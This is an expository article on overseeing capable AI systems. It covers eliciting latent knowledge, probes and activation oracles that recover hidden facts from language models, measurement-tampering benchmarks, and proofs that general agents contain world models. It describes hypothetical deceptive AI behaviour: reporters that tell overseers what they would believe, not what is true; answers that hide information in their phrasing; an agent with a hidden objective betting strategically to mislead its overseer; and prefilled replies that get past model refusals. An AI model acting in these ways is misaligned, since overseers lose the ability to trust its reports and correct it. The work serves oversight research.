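One remedy is to find cases where the person who supplies the label knows more than an observer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted human operator who runs the vault and tries to fool other people. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the camera is fine. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong.

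A reporter that simulates a more careful observer, one who checks all 100 vulnerabilities, answers correctly. It would fail only on an attack that uses something no person understands, such as an unknown effect in the camera's transistors, and the operator can't stage such an attack.

AI assistants could help people understand more, so that operators can stage more sophisticated attacks. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but object that explaining may take more resources than predicting. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can explain why each protein folds as it does. In that case, the predictor will have information that people and their assistants have not reached with the same resources. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed person possible with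 those resources and still miss some tampering.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its early 2022 contest announcement, that better data alone probably could not solve the problem. ARC expected a solution to need a training signal that depends on the model's internal structure as well as its behavior.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a version of this. They call an answer $y$ about a variable $Y$ *honest* if the system considers it at least as likely as any other answer $y'$, given its inputs $x$:

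$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{system}}(Y = y \mid x) \;\geq\; \Pr\nolimits_{\text{system}}(Y = y' \mid x).$$

An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. A capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are truthful, so rewarding correct answers seems like a good way to train it to be honest.

Training a predictor to report what it knows is difficult because the evaluator who rewards it has limited information. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every system that does as well as possible in training and beyond will answer as the evaluator would. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that does not favor one equally capable system over another may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. For example, a model trained on an engineer's correct verdicts about simple programs might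 learn either to spot bugs or to predict what the engineer would say. These two approaches give different verdicts when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The result for a perfect evaluator shows only what may happen, because real training reaches some solutions more easily than others, and developers can add biases of their own. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the case that most worries Christiano and colleagues.

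### Concepts that don't line up

In an *ontology mismatch*, the predictor's concepts don't correspond to human ones in any simple way. This could happen in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. A predictor could reason about gliders and rarely consider single cells, but it could also track every cell and have no concept of a glider. A person who asks the second kind of predictor about gliders needs a rule for which patterns of cells count as gliders.

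The predictor might model the vault as atoms, while people think of it as solid objects. A predictor might also use a coarser model than people do, forecasting events from principles about whole societies without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches that can't be described as a difference in scale. They point out that researchers recognize some of the computations inside large language models but not others, and that those models may become harder to understand as they improve.

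A mismatch also defeats *imitative generalization*, a more ambitious plan for the training data. Developers search for the changes to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best, and people then use the improved picture to label cases. But the best picture may have no variable for "diamond", in which case people could forecast very well with it but could not use it to check on the diamond they wanted to protect. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether this kind of mismatch made up 50% or 5% of the remaining problem.

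A related objection applies even to a reporter that really does translate. The labels don't determine what the reporter's words refer to, because the reporter can use any reading of the predictor's state that makes the labels come out true. Suppose the state contains a million on/off quantities and we have 20 yes-or-no labels. If each quantity matches each label half the time by chance, about one of the million will match all 20. If the reporter may also use rules of the form "these two quantities are equal", about 477,000 pairs will fit.

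With 60 labels, almost certainly no pair would fit by chance. But a reporter could still work out what people would say and then choose an interpretation of the predictor's state that gives the same answer. More labels wouldn't rule this reporter out, because it would fit every label people could supply, even though "diamond" would mean something different in each answer. The training signal would have to depend on how the predictor works. One suggestion is to train the reporter on the findings of researchers who study the predictor's internals, although it would also learn their misreadings.

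### Penalties for dishonest reporters

If both reporters fit the labels, developers could penalize some property that only the simulator has. Christiano and colleagues considered several such penalties and found a counterexample to each.

A penalty on complexity should favor the translator when the predictor is small, but it may favor the simulator when the predictor is large. The translator needs only definitions of people's concepts, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. That model stays the same size as the predictor grows, but the translator may get longer. If the simulator has length $H$ and the translator's length is $k$ times the predictor's size $P$, the penalty favors the honest translator only while $kP < H$.

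A penalty on computation time has the same weakness, but Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about it. A translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred, while a simulator has to redo the inference in the person's terms. The penalty would help if answering the training questions required difficult inference from the simulator but not from the translator. They couldn't say how to construct such questions. An encrypted message, for example, would be too hard for both the translator and the simulator.

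Developers could also penalize a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The simulator needs the finished video, which comes last, while the translator needs only the diamond's location, which the predictor computes earlier. This penalty can fail if a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, it is certain that a person will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible can therefore output "safe" before the predictor has computed whether the diamond will be stolen.

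Developers could also compare answers across cases. If two thefts are nearly identical and the reporter discloses only the one a person could detect, it is probably a simulator. A reporter could defeat this test by keeping its false answers consistent with each other. It is unclear whether that would take less computation than answering truthfully, and Christiano and colleagues called their own argument far from watertight.

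### The 2022 prizes

The contest drew 197 proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. A proposal could win by handling all the counterexamples already published, even if the judges then found a new one. The judges found a new counterexample for every main family of proposals.

Several entrants wanted to reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's state. When a safe plan and a theft produce the same video, the simulator gives the same answer for both, while the translator's answers differ. But a reporter can get the reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed. If a person who saw the video would put the chance of tampering at 10%, the reporter can say "tampered" for an arbitrary 10% of the states that lead to this video. Its answers then vary as much as honest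 ones might, but are unrelated to whether tampering occurred.

A stronger version requires the answers to be useful, for instance by helping a second AI reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Random answers would fail this test. But the reporter could pass it by secretly encoding the state in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can restrict the wording and the questions, but excluding every question that people can't check would also exclude questions about tampering.

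Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. In a series of thefts, the screen might go up in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two camera frames. What happens to the diamond barely changes from one theft to the next, but the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". It is hard to measure how much the world has changed, because a small change in the predictor's state can be a large change in its beliefs. If it stores them as sentences, for example, inserting the word "not" is enough.

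Others suggested making honesty useful to the predictor by having it hand part of its work to a model of human reasoning. It would have to describe the situation to that model in human terms. But the predictor could describe an imaginary room with a computer running whatever calculation it needs. The human model would work out what the computer displays, and the description would have almost no connection with the real room.

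Other proposals involved training the reporter on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead imitate an evaluator slightly better than the best one in training. If developers tag each judgment with the evaluator's level, they can request a level higher than any in the data, but nothing in training determines what the model should do with such a tag. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, training them under oversight of varying quality and then requesting the behavior that an ideal evaluator would want. The Alignment Research Center's objection applies here too, since no training example comes from an ideal evaluator.

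These counterexamples show that a method could fail but not how often it would, and most of them assume a predictor far more complicated than a model of a person. Christiano and colleagues use a worst-case standard, under which one plausible failure is enough to reject a method. Experiments have measured how well methods work on particular models.

### Probes on models that answer wrongly for Bob

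In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 sets of true-or-false questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum when its first digit is one too high, so he says that 23 + 41 = 74 is true.

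They then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, to predict the correct answer in Alice's prompts. The probes could have learned to predict either what is true or what the model is about to say, since the two agree whenever Alice is present. The same ambiguity exists between the translator and the simulator. Tests on Bob's prompts, which were not in the probes' training data, showed which one the probes had learned.

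The probes had mostly learned what is true. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. Untruthful and truthful performance in that test averaged 0.53 and 0.87, so recovering 75% of the gap gives a score of about 0.79. A separate detector, trained only on the model's activations for Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

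This is good evidence that honest generalization can happen without any special penalty, but it is an easy case. The models had learned to give correct answers whenever Alice appeared, so the truth was easy to access, and Bob's mistakes followed simple rules. The probes' success also depended on labels. Two methods for finding truth without labels recovered only 15% and 36% of the gap when trained on everyone's questions together.

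### Benchmarks for tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest experiment to the vault. It uses short generated computer programs in which a protector and a robber act on a list that contains a diamond. Three measurements then record how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printout of the vault mentions a diamond. In one program, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness, but the protector's code has already set the other two readings.

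A language model first learned to predict the measurements. The detectors then had to distinguish programs in which the diamond was really there from those in which all three measurements falsely indicated that it was. The detectors had measurements for every program, but these were known to be correct only for a trusted set of simple programs.

One of the better detectors used failed tampering attempts. When two measurements show a diamond and the third does not, tampering has usually occurred. A probe can learn the pattern of the model's activations in these cases, then detect it in cases where all three agree. On the diamond programs, four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines and, according to the paper's summary, came close to a probe trained on the true answers. On a set of stories about AI systems that fake their profits, the detector based on failed tampering did best but was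 still far from perfect.

On a fourth dataset, where the task was to tell whether a function was correct or had merely passed its tests, no technique beat the simplest baselines. The language model was poor at predicting the test results. Roger and colleagues also doubted that predicting whether a function would pass required knowing whether it was correct, just as forecasting the footage may not require knowing where the diamond is.

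The detector that learns from failed tampering relies on failed and successful tampering having something in common. ARC had listed, as one feature of a hard case, tampering that nobody can detect and that shares nothing recognizable with the detectable kind. The study also didn't include anyone trying to evade the detectors. Roger and colleagues left training agents with a reward for evading them to later work.

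### Secrets in language models since 2025

In recent auditing games, researchers have hidden specific facts in language models. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*). The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. They could recover it both by ordinary prompting and by examining the model's internals.

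*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by the same group, extended the test to two more kinds of model. One followed an instruction written in code and never revealed the instruction. The other gave answers suited to a user of one gender, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The auditor, a smaller language model, guessed the secret from the evidence a technique produced.

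In the most effective techniques, the auditor wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Methods that read the model's activations also helped in every setting, but less. Writing the start of the reply works because these models tend to refuse, and an unusual prompt can get around that. A human simulator would not have this tendency, so it would answer with what a person would conclude, however the overseer phrased the question.

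The closest thing to a working reporter is the *activation oracle*. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built one from a copy of the model under study. They gave it a prompt with placeholder positions followed by a question in plain English, and added the model's activations to the oracle's own at those positions. They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. It answered questions about a model's hidden instructions, classified texts, and guessed which words came just before or after a passage.

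They then tested it on models with secrets, although it had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model. It named the secret word 21% of the time, which is far from reliable, but the best earlier method that used the model's internals managed only 4%. For the coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, it matched or beat every other method, including those that only used prompts. Christiano and colleagues had hoped for this kind of generalization from easy questions to harder ones.

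*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes a failure that resembles human simulation. An oracle can reconstruct the text the model was processing and answer from it as any reader could, without using anything the model had inferred. Oracles also invent details and give answers too vague to be proved wrong.

To counter this, Bauer and colleagues trained the oracle on questions about a model's later reasoning, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. This training, together with changes to how the oracle receives activations, raised its score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They also asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. On the secret-word task, accuracy was 46.6% without this filter. With it, the oracle answered only 19.4% of the questions, but 94.3% of those answers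 were right.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts. It distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and the oracle being able to put it into words. An oracle that doesn't mention tampering may therefore have found none, or it may be unable to express what is in the activations.

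An alternative method needs no labeled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description, rewarding both for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions became more informative over training, and auditing agents that used them investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than the baselines did.

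This is close to the contest proposal in which a second AI reconstructs the predictor's state, and the same counterexample applies. A good reconstruction shows that the information is somewhere in the text, but the two models could encode it in the phrasing while the text, read plainly, means something else. The auditing results suggest that the plain meaning is often useful today, but they don't show that it would remain useful if the models were trained much longer for reconstruction alone.

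*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that already withhold facts, which avoids the worry that secrets planted by researchers are unusually easy to find. It checks whether each answer states a known fact, omits it or contradicts it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the same model to disclose what the first one does not, so that the second persona has direct access to the model's internal states.

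### How far average results go

Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe is useful even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. Like extra sensors, such a probe helps less when an optimizer searches for plans that pass every check.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a reporter that would hold up against such a search, whatever the predictor had learned. They disagreed about the prospects. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues stated the problem formally but did not offer a solution.

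The experiments provide the least evidence about ontology mismatch. The hidden facts were a word, an instruction, a gender or the answer to a question, all of which have ordinary names, and the models had learned from human writing. A direct test would need a fact that a model represents but people have no concept for. Researchers would have no answer key for such a fact unless they built a small world, like the Game of Life, in which they knew the correct translation and the people supplying the labels did not.

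## Whether a capable optimizer must contain a model of outcomes

Reporters and probes need a predictor to read from. Colognese's maze solver has one, but his thermostat does not, and an overseer can't assume that a new optimizer resembles the maze solver. The case for borrowing an optimizer's own predictions has four premises:

1. A capable optimizer has accurate predictions of what its actions lead to.
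2. Its actions depend on those predictions.
3. An overseer can read them.
4. They stay accurate when the overseer uses them for oversight.

If any one of these is false, the overseer may end up judging a future that the optimizer will not bring about.

The first premise is open to doubt, although it is hard to see how a system could reliably build a working factory without knowing what its actions do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior can come from reacting to the world directly, without an internal representation of it, and many successful AI agents have no explicit world model.

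Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem (1970) shows that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that every controller must contain a model of what it controls. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that it proves much less than this. A controller that takes the same action in every state meets the theorem's condition without modeling anything.

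### A definition of a general agent

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result from a premise about what an agent can achieve. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of all the $P_{ss'}(a)$.

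A goal is a requirement that certain states or actions occur now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repair steps in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

A general agent accepts any such goal and chooses actions to achieve it. For every goal with a depth of at most $n$, it must satisfy

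$$\Pr(\text{agent succeeds}) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\, \Pr(\text{best possible policy succeeds}),$$

where $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate. If the best policy would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.25$ has to manage at least 60%. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works or how developers trained it.

### Either-or goals

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose we want to know how often a worn switch turns on a lamp. We ask the agent to step left or right and then press the switch ten times. If it steps left, it succeeds when the lamp lights at most $k$ times, and if it steps right, it succeeds when the lamp lights more than $k$ times. The agent can't influence how often the lamp lights, so its chance of success depends on which way it steps.

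If each press works 30% of the time, the lamp lights at most twice with probability 38% and at most three times with probability 65%. An agent with no failures therefore steps right for $k = 0$, 1 and 2, and left from $k = 3$ onward. Dividing the switching point by the number of presses gives an estimate of 3/10. More presses would allow a finer estimate than multiples of 0.1.

We only need to see the agent's first action for each $k$, so nobody has to press the switch. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole world model.

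The estimate is less precise for a less capable agent. With $\delta = 0.5$, the agent may choose either alternative as long as that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. It could then switch at $k = 2$, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

### The error bound

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

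$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $n$ is the greatest depth at which the agent meets the definition and $\delta$ is its failure rate. Each attempt at a transition uses two subgoals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result. The first step adds one more, so $N$ attempts require a depth of $2N + 1$.

If an agent always does as well as the best policy ($\delta = 0$) on goals up to depth 51, which allows 25 attempts, the error is at most 0.1 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01, the error may reach 0.02, twice the probability itself.

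The method does miss such events. An event with probability 0.01 fails to occur in 25 attempts 78% of the time, so the agent bets that it won't happen. The agent makes the same choices on these goals for every probability from 0 to about 2.7%, so the method always estimates zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth may not need to learn some rare transitions. An overseer might care most about those transitions, because a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster could be reason enough to reject an objective.

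To bring the bound down to a tenth of the event's probability, an agent that never fails needs a depth of 201 for an event with even odds, 19,801 for a one-in-a-hundred event, and about 200 million for a one-in-a-million event.

Common events can also be a problem over long periods. By the safe-horizon formula with $\varepsilon = 1$, a model with an error of 0.1 is safe for about four steps at best. Eleven steps require an error of 0.01, which the bound guarantees for an event with even odds only at a depth of 5,001.

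The bound is more encouraging for agents that often fail. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but at depth 501 it has the same bound as the perfect agent at depth 51. An agent that succeeds even occasionally at very long tasks must therefore have a good model of common transitions, and an overseer most wants predictions for long tasks.

### Agents with only immediate goals

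The formula gives no bound for $n = 1$. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can narrow down an environment's probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals. Suppose two switches light a lamp with the same probability, and the agent's goal is to light the lamp on the next step. Either switch is then an optimal choice, whether the probability is 1% or 99%, so the choice reveals nothing about it. The proof extends this example to a whole environment.

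An overseer who uses MONA to make an optimizer safer may not also get access to its predictions. MONA agents optimize each step separately, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have a model of what their plans lead to.

### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The extraction method used simpler goals than the proof does. The agent chose between making a transition happen several times in a row and making it fail several times in a row.

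The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much more when the agent had more experience. After 500 steps, it had learned too little about the environment for deeper goals to recover much more information.

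None of these agents met the definition of a general agent. At every depth and amount of experience tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, and the average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that good average performance can be enough for the method to work, at least in a small environment.

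However, these agents already contained explicit world models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The extraction method had no access to these estimates, so the test shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that an agent trained without a model would develop one.

### Agents that choose at random

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half. An agent that flips a fair coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. With $N$ attempts, the new bound is

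$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For 25 attempts and $\delta = 0$, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.18 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01, it rises from 0.02 to 0.08, which is eight times the event's probability.

Cifuentes also assumes less about what the agent is good at. In the original proof, the two alternatives for 25 attempts together list every possible pattern of successes and failures, about 33.6 million. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two patterns are enough if the agent doesn't randomize and its failure rate is below one half. The error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$.

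### Agents that cannot see everything

In the same paper, Cifuentes proves that the bound for random agents still holds when the agent sees only part of the state. Surprisingly, it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Since the goal has no time limit, the agent can wander at random until it happens to press the switch ten times, possibly without noticing that it has succeeded. To choose well on the first step, it still has to know how often the switch works.

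The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state of the world. Cifuentes notes that an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world if the goals concern only what it observes. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

Goals about observations are the difficult case for an overseer. If the SmartVault's AI aims only to show a diamond on camera, the theorem doesn't establish whether the AI must model a theft that no camera shows.

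Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a similar limit with a different argument. He assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of tests, and lets it bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Good average performance then requires the agent to predict those observations, but the hidden dynamics can't be recovered without further assumptions, because different dynamics can produce the same observations.

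Simple yes-or-no bets don't even recover the agent's probabilities for observations, because an agent that bets "yes" on an event with a 60% chance will also bet "yes" at 90%. Nayebi instead offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced odds, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 if the agent makes no mistakes. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent distinctions that its goals never test.

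All these agents receive their goal as an input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that have to work out their task from experience. Their knowledge of the world must then be in their memory, so an overseer can't recover it by giving them different instructions.

### Uneven competence

A single failure rate for all goals is a strong assumption. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent doesn't randomize and considers only its goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 1, some deep enough goal will make it do worse than that rate allows. We therefore can't get an arbitrarily accurate model from such an agent by holding $\delta$ fixed and letting $n$ grow.

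Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time and certify the ones where the agent's choices match the true probability. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, the agent often got stuck going in circles.

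The certificates help an overseer decide where to trust an agent in a known environment. But issuing one requires the true probability or a reliable estimate of it, for example from a simulator or past records. An overseer who hopes to learn something new from the optimizer doesn't have that probability or a reliable estimate of it.

Without this check, an agent's behavior can mislead an overseer. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is always a false model of the world in which the same behavior would count as competent. An overseer who assumed the agent was competent could recover this false model and believe it.

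### Facts, beliefs and plans

The method of Richens and colleagues recovers how the environment works, which may differ from what the agent believes. The agent's beliefs closely match the environment only because the definition requires the agent to succeed in the real environment. Levine's delivery drone, whose map labels a highway as the delivery address, would fail at some deliveries, so it might not meet the definition.

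Richens and colleagues also describe a version of this result that applies to an agent's beliefs. If the agent acts almost optimally according to its own world model, the same method recovers that model with the same error bound, even if the model is wrong. An overseer could use the drone's beliefs to predict that it will fly to the highway, but would need accurate information about the world to predict that the pizza will land in traffic.

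The theorem also doesn't show that the agent plans with a model. The method would recover the transition probabilities from an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history, even though the table never simulates anything. Unlike the maze solver, the table would have no predicted end state for an overseer to read. The theorem supports the first premise only in the sense that the agent's policy contains the information needed to predict outcomes.

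An overseer could still extract the probabilities and run the simulation separately. The probabilities don't depend on the agent's objective, so the overseer could use them to predict the outcome of pursuing any objective it had detected. Richens and colleagues hope for something like this in fields where AI agents become capable before people can build good models of their own.

One obstacle is the number of transitions to ask about. Twenty states and five actions give 2,000, and a maze with 625 states and five actions gives almost 2 million. The overseer must also be able to describe every state in a goal, which again requires words like "diamond" to mean the same thing to the agent as to people.

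### An objective the overseer did not choose

The extraction method gives the agent one goal after another. But Colognese's overseer faces an optimizer that already has an objective and might pursue nothing else. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much such an optimizer's behavior reveals about its environment. They consider an agent that is optimal for one fixed, state-dependent reward function, and an observer who initially considers all possible environments equally likely.

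With $S$ states and $A$ actions, there are $A^S$ ways to assign one action to each state. Harwood and colleagues prove that each of these policies is the only optimal one in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides exactly

$$\log_2 A^S = S \log_2 A \ \text{bits}$$

of information about the environment, whatever the reward function, as long as it doesn't give every state the same reward. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. The environment has $20 \times 5 \times 19 = 1{,}900$ independent transition probabilities, so the policy reveals about one fortieth of a bit for each.

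An optimizer with one objective could still contain an excellent world model, but its choices wouldn't prove that the model exists or be enough to reconstruct it. An overseer would have to examine the system's internals.

Agents built from language models accept a wide range of instructions, so an overseer can realistically give them many different goals. But an agent with a hidden objective might answer strategically. If the overseer asks it to bet on how often an action disables a camera, it could step left when it expects to win by stepping right. It would then do badly on that goal and might no longer count as a general agent, so the theorem would no longer apply. The overseer could discover this only by letting the agent carry out the goal many times or by already knowing how often the action disables the camera.

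## Reading an optimizer's own predictions

The theorem on general agents suggests that a capable optimizer contains accurate information about what its actions do. An overseer can use that information only if the optimizer's actions depend on it, the overseer can read it, and it stays accurate once the overseer relies on it. Systems with a built-in world model are the easiest to check, because the overseer at least knows which part makes the predictions.

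### World models that don't output images

Most of the world models described so far predict something a person can look at, such as frames of Doom or video from a robot's cameras. Predicting images takes a lot of capacity, and much of it goes to details that don't matter for the task. A *value-equivalent model* predicts only rewards, values and policies, where the value of a situation is the total reward to expect from then on.

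The best-known example is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, simulated moves using the actual rules of Go, chess and shogi. MuZero learns its own model and still matched AlphaZero at those games. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its parts:

- A representation network turns the current observation into an internal state, a list of numbers.
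- A dynamics network takes an internal state and an action, and outputs the next internal state and a predicted reward.
- A prediction network takes an internal state and outputs a value and a policy, which suggests which actions to try.

MuZero plans by tree search. It simulates many action sequences with the dynamics network, spends more simulations on the promising ones, and uses the predicted value to estimate what happens after a simulation stops.

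To train these networks, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, runs its model through the same actions for $K$ steps, and adds up three errors at each step:

$$L = \sum_{k} \left[\, \ell_r(u_k, r_k) + \ell_v(z_k, v_k) + \ell_p(\pi_k, p_k) \,\right].$$

The first term compares the predicted reward $r_k$ with the actual reward $u_k$. The second compares the predicted value $v_k$ with a target $z_k$. In board games the target is the final result, and in Atari games it is the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the rest. The third compares the suggested policy $p_k$ with $\pi_k$, the share of search simulations that went to each action.

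No term in MuZero's training loss compares an internal state with an observation. If we scrambled every internal state with a reversible code and unscrambled it just before the next network read it, the predicted rewards, values and policies would stay the same. The training error would therefore be unchanged, and MuZero would play exactly as before. But a decoder that turned the old internal states into pictures would now produce nonsense.

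The losses also let the model discard information. If two situations lead to the same rewards, values and policies whatever the agent does next, the model can represent both with one internal state. In a SmartVault rewarded for showing a diamond on camera, a safe diamond and a theft hidden by a doctored picture could share a state, as long as no later action would make their rewards differ. A value-equivalent model may therefore not need to account for the doctoring, as a model that predicts footage must.

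Even a perfect value-equivalent model would be of little use to the judge, because it describes the future only in terms of the optimizer's objective, and the judge has to rate the outcome by a different standard. For example, the model can predict that a plan will earn 40 points, but not what the world will look like afterward.

### Plans the optimizer would not choose

Jinke He and colleagues tested how well MuZero's model predicts rewards. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a given series of actions with the total from the real environment.

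For the agent's own behavior, the predictions were almost exact over very short horizons and got worse as the horizon grew. The longest horizons tested were only ten steps for the pole and the lander and five for Breakout, the same lengths the model was trained on.

They then tried every possible action sequence of a fixed length, eight steps for the pole and four for the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. Models saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later, at least for the pole and the lander.

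When an overseer asks "What will happen if you carry out your plan?", the question is about behavior covered by the model's training data. The answer to "What would happen if you did something safer instead?" is less reliable if the optimizer has never tried the safer behavior. When the overseer compares the two, the predictions could make the alternative look useless only because the optimizer has no experience of it.

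The same errors affect MuZero's own planning. He et al. removed the policy's suggestions from the search, so that it treated all actions equally, and replaced the predicted values with random simulated play. This search worked with the real rules, but with the learned model it did much worse on the pole task and failed completely on the lander task and Breakout. The policy's suggestions normally keep the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

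It is also unclear how much MuZero's choices depend on the simulated futures. Full MuZero did substantially better with search than when it followed the policy network directly, but some of that gain could come from the value estimates. When He and colleagues removed the value estimates but kept the policy's suggestions, search in the learned model improved on the policy only a little for the pole and the lander, and not at all in Breakout. They also cite an earlier study in which search added little to a trained agent's performance in most domains. The simulated futures an overseer reads might therefore have only a small influence on what the agent does.

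### Pictures from MuZero's internal states

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, tried to make MuZero's simulated futures visible. They trained MuZero on small-board Go, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a decoder that reconstructs the observation from the internal state, and included its errors in the training loss. For the Atari games, they also rewarded agreement between the internal state the model predicted and the one it computed from the real observation.

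Adding the decoder did little harm to playing strength. The version with a decoder scored about 62% against the ordinary version in Go and 57% in Gomoku. It did slightly worse in Breakout and Pong and better in Ms. Pacman. Developers who want a readable world model may be able to train one without giving up much performance. However, the extra loss pushed the model's internal states to contain pictures, so the result doesn't show that ordinary MuZero's states contain them.

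The decoded boards were accurate for familiar positions in the board games. In Atari games, the outlines were mostly right, but small moving objects were often blurred or missing. The pictures got worse the further ahead the model simulated, especially beyond the five steps used in training. They were also worse for situations from early in training, which the final agent no longer encountered.

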